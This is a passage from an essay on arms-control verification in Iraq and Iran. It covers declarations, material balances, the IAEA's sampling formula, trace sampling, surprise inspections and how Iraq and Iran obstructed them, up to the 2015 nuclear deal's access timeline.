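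Tucker calls Iraq's method "cheat and retreat". When inspectors produced evidence that Iraq could not refute, Iraq admitted that part of the programme and said its disclosure was now complete. It gave up its cover stories gradually. Iraqi officials at first said that the Tarmiya enrichment plant was for testing transformers, and that the first calutrons inspectors saw were mass spectrometers, which are laboratory instruments that sort atoms by weight. The second story was plausible because a calutron is in effect a mass spectrometer enlarged to collect material as well as measure it.

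Iraqi officials also tried to work out how much the inspectors knew, and wrote their declarations to fit. As a result, Tucker says, the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Because Iraq had shaped one account to match the other, their agreement did very little to confirm that either was accurate.

The inspectors responded by withholding some of what they knew from Iraq. If a later declaration left out something the inspectors could already prove, they learned that Iraq was still hiding things. UNSCOM also sent copies of the declarations to about 60 governments, and some replied with intelligence on sites that Iraq had omitted. But when inspectors withhold evidence, a government that wants to settle a doubt may not know what the doubt is.

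Even a false declaration gave inspectors something to test. Iraq said its biological programme had been limited to defensive research by 10 scientists. According to FAS, it also claimed the work had produced only 10 basic research papers, on three kinds of bacteria. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had named senior officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme. The gap in the staff list gave inspectors good reason to keep looking, but they needed other evidence to learn who the missing people were and what they had done.

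Iraq's declarations became much longer and more detailed after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. In October, UNSCOM (1995) reported that much of the new information contradicted what Iraq had said before, and that UNSCOM would have to revise some of its own assessments. Iraq said that it had destroyed many of the original papers, so officials had reconstructed some figures from memory, guesswork and calculation. The inspectors were sceptical. At a meeting in Vienna in March 1998, experts convened by UNSCOM went through the latest biological declaration chapter by chapter with an Iraqi delegation and judged it incomplete and inadequate (UNSCOM, 1998).

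UNMOVIC judged Iraq's declarations more favorably in 2007, writing that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 seemed to have been accurate. One exception was a site where Iraq had destroyed biological agent in bulk, which Iraqi scientists revealed only in 2004, to the Iraq Survey Group. The experts in Vienna may still have been right, because a declaration can be mostly true but too poorly documented to confirm. Iraq had also called so many false declarations final that inspectors had little reason to believe it when its declarations became more accurate.

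UNMOVIC also thought inspectors had asked for too much information. From 1994 Iraq had to file a new declaration every six months for each site under monitoring. Inspectors collected details in case they proved useful, never used many of them, and rarely got to know the declarations well. Vague terms such as "capable of being modified" confused the Iraqis, and inspectors disagreed about them too. The declarations were most useful for comparing a site's figures from year to year and with what inspectors saw there.

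### The missing growth medium

To check quantities, inspectors draw up a material balance. They add up what a country bought or made, subtract what it used, destroyed or still holds, and call the remainder unaccounted for. UNSCOM needed these balances both to establish what Iraq had done and to monitor it afterwards. In June 1995, it told the Security Council that it could not monitor Iraq from a sound starting point without knowing, as far as possible, what had become of Iraq's earlier capabilities (UNSCOM 1995).

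The balance is hard to calculate when quantities are large. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records that by April 1994 Iraq had declared 4,340.5 tons of chemical agents and 17,657 tons of traceable imported ingredients. A one per cent error in the second figure would be about 177 tons. Iraq had also fired much of its chemical stock at Iranian troops in the 1980s, and inspectors could not count what had been fired.

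The biological balance was simpler. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 alone. According to Tucker, UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons, leaving 17 unexplained. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospitals, which grow bacteria from patients to diagnose infections. It said that it had sent the missing medium to four regional clinics and that all four had burned down in the riots after the 1991 war.

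UNSCOM could not search the clinics, which no longer existed, so it tested the parts of Iraq's account that did not depend on them. Between 1987 and 1994, Iraq's hospitals had used less than 200 kg of this kind of medium a year in total. At that rate, 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. UNSCOM also learned from the suppliers that the medium did not include the types that hospitals use most, although it was suitable for growing anthrax.

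The packaging did not fit hospital use either. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of 100 grams to 1 kg. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. One 100 kg drum held at least six months' supply for all the country's hospitals, and most of it would have spoiled before they could use it.

UNSCOM did not need an Iraqi witness for any of this. The most important records were abroad, and UNMOVIC later found that Iraq could not erase them. It counted more than 200 foreign suppliers that had provided major items to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 foreign bank branches that had handled the payments. But access to the records depended on the goodwill of governments and companies, and some refused to help.

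The missing medium was strong evidence that Iraq was lying about the hospitals, but much weaker evidence of what it had made. Inspectors had estimated production at Iraq's plants from the medium, equipment and staff available and the theoretical time needed for each batch. This showed how much Iraq could have made, but UNMOVIC criticised the inspectors for giving too little thought to how productive the plants were likely to have been.

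Small quantities are harder to interpret. Smithson's *Germ Gambits* cites the political scientist Marie Isabelle Chevrier, who argued that for nearly any biological agent there is a range of quantities that would suit either a peaceful or a hostile purpose. Within that range, inspectors have to judge what the owner intends. Iraq's 17 tons of medium far exceeded any plausible hospital need, so this problem hardly arose. If only a few hundred kilograms had been missing, inspectors might have accepted Iraq's explanation.

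In the spring of 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that it could only conclude that Iraq had used such materials at least partly for weapons. On 1 July, five weeks before Kamel defected, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for offensive use. The evidence on the medium probably helped prompt the admission, but Iraq also wanted the Council to lift the oil embargo, which was unlikely while the biological questions remained open.

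*Unveiling the horrors* (1995), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reported that Iraq was "finally coming clean". At the time, Iraq still denied having put the agents into weapons, and it admitted to filled bombs and missile warheads only after Kamel had defected. Suppliers' records could show that Iraq had the means to grow bacteria in bulk, but Iraq had filled the bombs itself, so foreign companies had no record of that work.

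Inspectors also weakened some of their own balances by rushing. In September 1991 they supervised the destruction of many empty bombs at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, and counted them by type without noting their markings. Some of the bombs turned out to have been meant for biological agents, and UNSCOM had to ask Iraq for its video of the destruction to check the numbers. Similar haste with missiles led to two years of digging up wreckage to recover details that inspectors could have written down at the time.

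### Two opinions of Al Hakam

Inspectors can also check whether a factory's design and equipment fit what it is supposed to make. In the best-known example, a drier at Al Hakam could produce particles too fine for spraying on crops. The drier led inspectors to the right conclusion about the plant, but the agents that Iraq later confessed to making there in bulk were liquids. Equipment can therefore show that a cover story is false without showing exactly what the plant did.

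Inspectors suspected Al Hakam for years before they could prove anything. Iraq declared the site in May 1991 as a plant for making vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. The first team arrived in September, which gave Iraq four months to decontaminate, plaster and repaint the site. According to UNMOVIC, some members of that team strongly suspected banned work, while others were fairly confident there had been none.

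The summary of the team's inspection report said there was "absolutely no evidence" that Al Hakam had taken part in a weapons programme, although it expressed some concern about the plant's possible future role. But the team's debriefing report called the plant "highly suspicious". Both statements could be true, because inspectors can have good reasons for suspicion and still lack proof. UNMOVIC thought the summary's wording had probably made UNSCOM treat the plant as less urgent, and that a fuller account of the doubts might have brought inspectors back sooner. It recommended that reports use defined levels of confidence, such as "evidence", "probability" and "possibility".

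UNMOVIC also noted that the inspectors had not compared Al Hakam with similar plants. The inspectors explained away many of its odd features as typical of Iraq. A comparison with the vaccine plant at Dora, in Baghdad, would have shown that Al Hakam's heavy security and military layout were unusual, because Dora had neither.

The same comparison would have wrongly cleared the Dora plant. Inspectors visited it from September 1991 and saw that it could produce biological agents, but they judged it legitimate because its layout still matched the original design by a foreign company. In August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents there, which had required only small changes to the plant.

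### How many items to check

The IAEA draws up material balances for nuclear plants too. Some material is nearly always unaccounted for, because nobody can measure tonnes of it perfectly. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, the error could be as much as 80 kg. A significant quantity of plutonium is only 8 kg, so an error that large could hide the theft of enough plutonium for several bombs.

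Inspectors also have to confirm that the stock on the books exists and is what the operator says it is. They may face hundreds of sealed containers and have time to measure only some of them. To decide how many to check, the IAEA uses this formula:

n = N[1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)]

Here N is the number of items on the operator's list, and d is the number the operator has falsified, for instance by replacing their contents. Inspectors want to catch at least one falsified item with probability P, and n is the number of items they must check to do so.

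If inspectors choose n of the N items at random, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d of them are left out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors want this to equal 1 − P, and solving for n gives the formula.

For example, a store might hold 200 containers, each with 2.5 kg of uranium-235. A state that wanted one significant quantity, 25 kg, would have to empty ten of them, so N is 200 and d is 10. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the theft, P is 0.9. The tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, and 1 minus that is 0.206. Multiplying by 200 gives just over 41, so the inspectors round up and check 42 containers.

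Checking about a fifth of the containers is enough because the thief escapes detection only if inspectors miss all ten falsified containers. If one container held enough for a bomb, d would be 1 and inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 for the same chance of detection. The number of checks also depends on the chance of detection they want. With ten falsified containers, 14 checks would give them an even chance of catching at least one, while a 99 per cent chance would take 74.

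The calculation works only if the operator cannot predict which containers inspectors will choose, and if the inspectors recognise a falsified container when they measure it. Someone could instead take 5 per cent from each of the 200 containers, which also adds up to 25 kg. A quick test that only distinguishes full containers from empty ones would miss this. The IAEA therefore combines quick tests on many items with precise measurements on a few.

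More checks would not help inspectors find an undeclared site, because N is the number of items on the state's own list. If the state keeps ten more containers in an unreported tunnel, inspectors have no chance of picking one of them. They could measure all 200 declared containers, find every gram in place, and still know nothing about the tunnel. Iraq's declared fuel at Tuwaitha passed inspection in this way.

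*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear plants because it concentrated on declared ones. Baker adds that the weapons programmes involved were all exposed or abandoned before they had produced a bomb. But sampling items from a declared list cannot explain how a plant missing from that list was found. In Iran, inspectors have been unable to check even the declared list for much of the enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025.

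### Traces in Iraq

Samples can reveal work that a government did not declare, if inspectors can get to the right place. For uranium, laboratories measure the proportions of different kinds of uranium atom in single particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a particle contains 20 per cent uranium-235, someone has enriched it, possibly elsewhere. For chemical weapons, laboratories can look for the substances that remain after the agent has broken down.

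Iraq's VX, a nerve agent so toxic that a drop on the skin can kill, was impure and decomposed within days or weeks, so inspectors had little hope of finding any intact. In 1997 they found its breakdown products on equipment from a chemical plant. Other evidence had already shown that Iraq had made VX and at which plant, so the samples confirmed what inspectors knew. UNMOVIC thought that inspectors should have taken samples routinely from the start, without waiting for a specific suspicion.

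Inspectors waited even longer to test pieces of Iraqi missile warheads, which they first examined in 1992 but did not have thoroughly analysed until 1998. An American laboratory then reported breakdown products of VX on some fragments, but French and Swiss laboratories did not confirm VX. Iraq said it had never filled a warhead with the agent. The laboratories had tested different fragments, so their results did not strictly contradict each other, but they also did not settle whether Iraq's statement was true.

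UNMOVIC's procedures were meant to reduce such disputes. Where possible, inspectors divided each sample, perhaps into four parts. They sent two to separate outside laboratories, gave one to Iraq and kept one. Testing samples this way also protected against false positives from portable chemical detectors, which often reacted when no weapons agent was present. UNMOVIC warned that inspectors could draw many wrong conclusions from these alarms.

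For anthrax, the main problem was false negatives. When inspections began in 1991, laboratories had no good way to analyse biological samples that contained a mixture of disinfectants. UNMOVIC reports that better methods later detected the anthrax strain from Iraq's weapons programme in the same samples, which inspectors had held for years. UNMOVIC recommended keeping part of every sample for 15 years.

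Inspectors also missed evidence by not sampling for it. The first biological team to visit Salman Pak, in August 1991, took samples from some bunkers but from none of the buildings at the research site. The team saw no purpose in sampling the laboratories that were still standing, because Iraqi crews had emptied and cleaned them. It also did not sample the wreck of the steel inhalation chamber. UNMOVIC later judged that the team would have had a significant chance of finding traces of biological agents if it had sampled the laboratories. At Al Hakam, inspectors took a few samples in 1991 but left the plant's dump alone until Iraq declared it in 1995. They did not sample the equipment at Dora until Iraq was about to confess or had already done so.

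UNMOVIC concluded that negative samples can easily mislead, especially at a site that someone has thoroughly cleaned. As an invented example, suppose inspectors start with a 50 per cent chance that a building housed banned work. If the building has not been cleaned and inspectors would find traces of banned work nine times in ten, a negative result cuts that chance to about 9 per cent. If cleaning means they would find traces only two times in ten, the same result cuts it only to about 44 per cent. Inspectors therefore need to know what happened to a building before they can judge how much weight to give a negative sample.

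### Kalaye Electric and Turquzabad

In the case of the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, the IAEA had to account for missing uranium as well as particles. In early 2003, Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but that nobody had tested centrifuges there with uranium. It also said it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help. Inspectors then checked the uranium that Iran had secretly imported from China and found that 1.9 kg of uranium gas was missing from two small cylinders. Iran suggested that the valves had leaked and the gas had escaped in the summer heat.

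The particles that inspectors found at Kalaye Electric, despite its renovation, made this account hard to defend. Some were low-enriched uranium and some were highly enriched uranium, which inspectors had also found at Natanz. Iran had not declared any material that matched the particles. It said they had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad, which contradicted its claim to have developed the centrifuges alone. When Iran admitted the centrifuge tests that October, it also accounted for the missing gas.

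Iran had lied about the tests, but its explanation for the highly enriched particles was largely right. In 2005 the IAEA obtained centrifuge parts from Pakistan and compared the uranium on them with what it had found in Iran. It concluded that the results, on balance, supported Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from abroad. Without this comparison, the agency could have exposed the secret tests and then wrongly concluded that Iran had also made uranium close to weapons grade.

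The IAEA had more difficulty with Turquzabad, a district on the edge of Tehran. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse there and had begun to empty it. Iranian media said it was a carpet-cleaning business. After satellite pictures showed containers leaving the site, inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found uranium particles whose mix of isotopes had been altered. Iran had never declared nuclear material at the site.

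Iran gave the agency several accounts of the warehouse, and in 2022 suggested that a third party might have planted the uranium as sabotage. The IAEA said it had no evidence of this and that Iran had not given a technically credible explanation. The agency compared samples and satellite pictures and concluded that the containers had come from Varamin, another undeclared site, where it believed Iran had processed uranium until 2003. In 2025 it judged that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment, or both, at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and said it did not know where they were now.

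The movement of the containers and the link with Varamin fit the IAEA's account much better than they fit sabotage. The suggestion of sabotage was not absurd, since Israel had named the site and had a strong interest in discrediting Iran. It would also be difficult to disprove from the particles alone, because anyone who planted uranium could have chosen particles that looked incriminating. The samples showed that uranium had been at the warehouse, but not how much there had been or where it had gone.

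Some surprising traces have harmless explanations. In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow and found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent. Iran said the level had briefly fluctuated while operators changed how the machines ran. The IAEA found that the available information was not inconsistent with this, and said it had no further questions at that stage. A brief peak in enrichment can leave a few such particles, so inspectors have to measure the stock itself to see whether a plant is producing such material in quantity.

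### Combining the evidence on VX

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's VX work by using six methods alongside their site visits. UNMOVIC lists what each contributed:

| Method | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Checking purchase records | Showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of the ingredients |
| Asking former suppliers | Helped confirm the purchases |
| Searching for documents | Turned up some records of VX work |
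| Interviewing Iraqi scientists and technicians | Helped identify gaps in Iraq's declarations |
| Debriefing defectors | Added information about putting VX into weapons |
| Taking samples | Identified breakdown products of VX |

None of these was enough by itself. The ingredients had other uses, and a scientist or defector could lie. UNMOVIC warned that Iraq had given inspectors forged and misleading documents, and that some genuine ones were only drafts or private notes. It doubted that documents alone would expose a hidden programme. Samples were the hardest evidence for Iraq to explain away, but inspectors first had to know which equipment to test.

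The methods were useful together because Iraq would have had to defeat each one in a different way. Coaching a scientist would not change a supplier's accounts, and burning records in Baghdad would not remove chemical traces from the inside of a pipe. Combining methods helps less when two pieces of evidence have the same origin. For example, a purchase record and a supplier's statement may both describe one sale, so their agreement adds less than a chemical trace from the plant would.

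In 1992 and 1993, experts met to consider how to check compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. According to Smithson, they assessed 21 possible measures, both on-site and off-site, and similarly concluded that a combination would work best.

The six methods together did not establish the full scale of Iraq's VX programme. Iraq eventually declared making 3.9 tonnes, but inspectors had too few documents from 1989 and 1990 to confirm this. UNMOVIC could not say with confidence whether Iraq had ever mastered industrial-scale production. Other balances had similar gaps. UNSCOM (1996) told the Security Council that inspectors had eliminated large quantities of Iraq's banned weapons and materials, but "relatively minor, but highly significant" quantities remained unaccounted for. Inspectors would never be able to close some of those gaps because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons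 in 1991.

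## Surprise inspections and how they were blunted

Swab samples and documents can expose a false declaration only if inspectors reach the evidence before someone moves it. In Iraq, UNSCOM and the IAEA therefore visited undeclared sites without notice. These visits exposed much of the nuclear programme in 1991, but inspectors found much less after 1992. Iraq had learned to predict many of the visits and to hold inspectors at the gate when it couldn't, and it also had less left to hide.

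### From New York to the factory gate

UNSCOM's staff in New York chose which sites to inspect. At first they relied on tips from governments. From September 1991 they could also send a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane on loan from the United States, over places they chose and keep the film. Tucker reports that by 1996 an office at headquarters was picking most of the suspect sites itself. Its staff compared aerial photographs with inspection reports and information from companies that had sold equipment to Iraq.

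The inspectors gathered in Bahrain to train and plan. For a no-notice visit, they studied a detailed map of the site drawn from aerial photographs. They then flew to an air base about 70 km west of Baghdad and drove into the city, where the chief inspector told Iraqi officials the mission's purpose but not which site the team would visit.

The team travelled by road or helicopter with its Iraqi minders and took a roundabout route so that the minders could not work out the destination until the last moment. On arrival, inspectors told the workers to stay until the search was over, and helicopters hovered overhead in case anyone carried anything out. The team walked through the buildings and questioned the staff. At some chemical and biological plants, it also took samples indoors and outdoors and brought them to a laboratory in Baghdad.

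Tucker did not expect such visits to produce conclusive proof often, especially at dual-use plants. He valued short notice because it forces a violator to rush the clean-up, which makes mistakes more likely. A quick visit can also show that a suspicion was wrong. In July 1991 the United States told UNSCOM that satellites had spotted undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base, and UNSCOM sent a team within 48 hours. The missiles were decoys. The inspectors had them destroyed anyway, so that analysts would not count them as missiles in later pictures.

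### What surprise achieved in 1991

The convoy chase of June 1991 depended on satellites as well as surprise. When Iraq moved the calutron parts out of Abu Ghraib, American satellites followed the trucks. According to Tucker, UNSCOM's headquarters traced them to a military transport compound at Fallujah and told the inspectors over a secure link. Iraq did not know that UNSCOM had found the new hiding place, so the trucks were still there when the team arrived, and the drivers had to leave in full view of the inspectors.

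In September the IAEA's sixth team went looking for documents, and at the Nuclear Design Center in Baghdad it found papers and microfilm about the design of a nuclear weapon. The find led to the four-day stand-off in the car park, during which the inspectors talked to their headquarters and to journalists by satellite telephone. The papers the team obtained on this mission included a progress report on the bomb work at Al Atheer.

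The inspectors reached the archive by surprise, but they kept the documents because they refused to leave without them and because a united Security Council threatened Iraq. Without the Council's backing, they might have left without the documents.

Iraq also tried to frighten inspectors out of making such visits. Tucker quotes David Kay, who led the team in the car park, describing threatening telephone calls at night, ransacked hotel rooms and bombs placed on UN vehicles. People whom Iraq described as angry civilians attacked inspectors several times. Tucker thought the intimidation backfired, because the agencies responded by making more surprise visits and seizing more documents.

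### How Iraq learned the targets

After 1992, inspectors repeatedly found nothing when they raided sites where foreign intelligence services expected missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or nuclear material. Some sites looked as if someone had carefully cleaned them for the visit. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi counterintelligence, which bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, tapped their telephones and listened to their radio traffic.

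Iraq also placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad office. After Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, he met Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, in Amman. Kamel recognised Ekéus's interpreter as an agent he had planted in the commission, and refused to make a statement in front of the man.

UNSCOM took a long time to accept that Iraq knew its plans. Many of its inspectors had military or intelligence backgrounds and understood secrecy, but they worked within the United Nations, where officials were used to sharing information freely. Eventually UNSCOM set up secure rooms in Baghdad and New York, restricted the circulation of its reports and gave inspectors radio call-signs to use in place of their names. According to UNMOVIC, technicians also swept the offices for bugs from time to time, and inspectors sent their most sensitive material by messenger.

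Secrecy made it harder for the inspectors to coordinate. Several teams worked in Iraq at once and shared vehicles, medics and translators, so someone had to know roughly what each was doing. UNMOVIC recounts that two teams sometimes turned up at the same site at the same time. Other teams arrived at what they thought was a new site and learned that their colleagues inspected it regularly.

Some of the warning came from the inspectors' own safety rules. They needed a helicopter to reach a distant site, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not fire on it. Inspectors tried to hide their destination by reserving a large block of airspace. But an official who knew of only one secret store in that block could guess where they were going, and had all night to empty it.

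Iraq also looked for patterns in the timing of visits. UNSCOM's last report on monitoring, part of the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), warned that Iraq seemed to have identified periods and places in which inspectors would come. Iraq could therefore work out when it was safe to do something banned, in periods UNSCOM called "sanctuaries in time". UNSCOM proposed new bases in Mosul and Basra, from which inspectors could have reached practically every listed site within two hours. UNMOVIC later opened an office in Mosul.

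The leaks do not explain all the empty sites. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, so many of the raids probably found nothing because there was nothing there. At the time, inspectors had few ways to tell a site that Iraq had emptied the night before from one that had never held anything. Monitoring cameras sometimes helped. UNMOVIC reports that in some factories they showed whether staff were preparing for a visit.

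### Delays at the gate

Even when Iraq did not know the target in advance, it could stop inspectors at the entrance. On 5 July 1992 UNSCOM asked to search the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad because of an intelligence tip that documents on ballistic missiles were there. Iraq refused, and inspectors watched the building for 17 days, then left after a man attacked one of them. Iraq let a team in at the end of the month, after the Security Council had threatened military action, and the team found no missile archive.

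On 8 March 1996 Iraq blocked another missile team at the Irrigation Ministry. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who entered or left. After 18 hours, Ekéus and Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, agreed that part of the team could search the building. The inspectors found a burning incinerator inside. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, said that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out". Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, admitted that Iraq had probably destroyed any incriminating documents before the inspectors got in.

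Inspectors watching the doors cannot stop someone inside from burning papers, and UNMOVIC doubted that inspections could ever be fast enough to save documents from a government determined to destroy them. Watching the doors works better for large objects. Three days after the incident at the ministry, the same team waited 11 hours to enter a Republican Guard barracks south-east of Baghdad, where an American official said Iraq might have hidden Scud launchers. A launcher is the size of a lorry, so inspectors who had surrounded the barracks would have had a fair chance of seeing one leave.

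Iraq also stalled inspectors in less confrontational ways, such as blaming the traffic or the weather. At Salman Pak, soldiers put live munitions and a radioactive source in bunkers that inspectors were about to search, so the team had to wait for someone to remove the munitions and for a nuclear expert. At a nearby field where UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had buried biological weapons, Muslim clergymen pleaded for two hours that the ground was a cemetery. The inspectors dug it up over several days and found nothing incriminating. So Iraq sometimes obstructed inspectors even where they would have found nothing incriminating.

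### Inspecting the people who hid the weapons

After Kamel defected, Iraq led inspectors on 20 August 1995 to a chicken farm where it had stored crates of weapons documents, which it had hidden in various places since 1991. Someone must have collected, moved and guarded them without UNSCOM noticing. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes how UNSCOM then shifted its effort from suspected weapons sites to the organisations that did the hiding. Even if a missile is in a different shed every week, the unit that moves it needs barracks, radios, drivers and orders.

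The new inspections began in March 1996. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) describes how UNSCOM sent a team in May to interview officials about the chicken farm. Iraq admitted to an organised campaign between mid-1991 and March 1993 to collect and hide documents on how to make banned weapons. When the team began asking about the security services, Iraq ended the interviews.

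Between 10 and 16 June another team tried to enter six sites connected mainly with the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard. Iraq refused entry to four of them, though Tucker says it declared five bases off limits. Iraqi troops aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters. Until then, Tucker notes, Iraq had delayed inspections but not rejected them outright.

Ekéus went to Baghdad and reached an agreement with Aziz on 22 June. Iraq promised immediate access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. UNSCOM would use special procedures at a small number of sensitive sites, where normally only four inspectors would go in at first. Iraq then listed the services whose sites it considered sensitive: the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and three security and intelligence services. The list covered the units that UNSCOM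 most wanted to investigate.

The agreement held for less than a month. On 16 and 18 July Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site because the road passed through "presidential areas". The Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that Iraq often used this label for places UNSCOM wanted to see. Aziz then offered to show inspectors round himself, and they went on 21 July, five days after their first attempt. The site was a transport and communications base of the Special Republican Guard. Iraq agreed that vehicle movements near the base might look suspicious but said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars shaped like Scuds, and UNSCOM asked where the pillars were.

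UNSCOM learned more from interviews than from these visits. Iraq had claimed that Kamel ran the concealment with only two officers from his bodyguard, and that the government had learned of the documents from a girlfriend of Kamel's one day before handing them over. But the farm's manager said he had told the Special Security Organization about the boxes ten days before the handover. In August, Iraqi officials revealed that officers of the Special Republican Guard had also hidden the most important production tools and banned components from all the major missile projects.

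UNSCOM could not always choose whom it interviewed. In July 1996 Iraq insisted on selecting the witnesses for a biological inspection team and setting the rules for questioning them, and Ekéus withdrew the team after three days. UNMOVIC reports that inspectors also often asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, which rarely worked.

The United Nations (1997) described the concealment inspections as unprecedented and said they were meant to expose Iraq's concealment system and reach any weapons and documents it protected. The inspections continued under Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler. In September 1997 inspectors waiting to enter a sensitive site filmed guards burning papers and emptying the ash into a river. Later that month an unannounced team caught men leaving a food laboratory in Baghdad with a briefcase containing test kits for dangerous bacteria and papers from the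 Special Security Organization. The kits might have pointed to biological weapons, but the organization also protected Saddam Hussein and had good reason to test his food for poison. Iraq stopped the inspectors when they tried to investigate further at the organization's offices.

Inspectors made their most valuable find in July 1998 at the headquarters of the Iraqi air force, where they discovered a document listing the special munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s. According to the United Nations report of January 1999, the document showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and ignored the Security Council's demands to return it. A similar confrontation in 1991 had ended with inspectors leaving with the papers, but by 1998 the Council was divided and Iraq had less to fear from it.

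Iraq complained that these inspections were designed to provoke confrontations and had little to do with disarmament. It also called them a cover for foreign spying, which later proved partly true. UNSCOM had good grounds to investigate, because it had strong evidence that Iraq had run a "systematic, centrally controlled mechanism" for hiding things, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies account puts it. But the inspections found no hidden weapons, and they revealed much more about how Iraq had hidden things in the past than about whether it was still doing so. Iraq's refusals did little to settle this, because the services under inspection also guarded Saddam, and Iraq may have been protecting him.

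### Eight presidential sites

By the winter of 1997–98 the dispute had narrowed to eight presidential sites, which together covered about 31 square kilometres and held more than 1,000 buildings. Iraq said the sites were symbols of its sovereignty. UNSCOM objected that a country could hide almost anything in an area that large. The United States prepared to bomb Iraq, and in February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad to negotiate.

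Under the agreement he signed on 23 February, a special group of UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors would inspect the eight sites, with senior diplomats observing. The usual rules applied everywhere else. The first visits began on 26 March, so Iraq had more than four weeks to prepare. The inspectors found no banned items. The buildings were largely empty, and the sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers.

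These visits had some value as a precedent, because Iraq had conceded that inspectors could enter its palaces. But they were almost worthless as a search. Iraq could have moved any weapons or records in the first few days, so inspectors could not tell from the empty rooms whether the palaces had ever held any.

The argument over access also took up time that UNSCOM could have spent on weapons. In a year-by-year summary of its work, UNSCOM (1998) listed resolving crises over access among its main tasks for 1998. In April the United Nations (1998) reminded the Security Council that access was only a means of removing Iraq's banned weapons. In its report of January 1999, it questioned whether a credible monitoring system should have special rules for sensitive sites at all, since Iraq had gone on to dispute the rules themselves. Resolution 1441 abolished the special treatment of the palaces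 in November 2002, and UNMOVIC's inspectors entered a palace in Baghdad within weeks.

### Iran: two hours, 24 days and three and a half years

In Iran, surprise visits have worked best at declared enrichment plants. Inspectors know where these plants are and want to check whether operators are enriching uranium further than they say. Since the early 1980s, inspectors at centrifuge plants have usually been able to enter the centrifuge hall within two hours of asking. Operators would struggle to rearrange a large cascade and put it back in that time. Iran accepted unannounced visits at Natanz in 2007.

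On 21 January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow and saw that Iran had connected two cascades in a way substantially different from what it had declared. The samples they took the next day contained the uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. With a few days' warning, Iran could have changed the pipes back to the declared arrangement, although the particles might still have revealed what it had done.

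The wait could last years at undeclared sites. Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran. Iran let inspectors visit parts of it twice in 2005, and they found nothing unusual. The IAEA later received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000, in which it could test the explosives for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had chosen which areas to visit in 2005 from satellite pictures, without knowing about the chamber, and the building that supposedly held it was not in any of those areas.

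Early in 2012 the IAEA asked to see the building. Iran refused, saying that Parchin was a conventional military site and that the agency had already been there. Satellite pictures soon showed water running from the building, demolition work nearby and crews scraping away soil. In September 2015, more than three and a half years after the request, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, walked through the building and found it empty. Iranian staff took the samples while the IAEA supervised, an arrangement that critics said was too generous to Iran.

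The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few for the IAEA to conclude that anyone had used nuclear material there. The samples also did not support Iran's statement that it had stored chemicals in the building. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to check what had happened. It never confirmed that the chamber had been there, which Iran could cite as proof that the suspicion was baseless. Inspectors could have tested the allegation far better if they had arrived in February 2012.

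The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had Parchin in mind when they set a time limit for such disputes. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work at a site, it would first explain its concerns and ask Iran to clarify them. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access, and this request started the clock:

| Days after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 14 | Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or another way to settle the concern |
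| Up to 21 | If they fail, a commission of the deal's eight members decides what Iran must do, by at least five votes |
| Up to 24 | Iran carries out the decision |

The eight members were Iran, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The Americans and Europeans had five votes between them, so they could overrule the other three. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans would have needed Russia or China to reach five.

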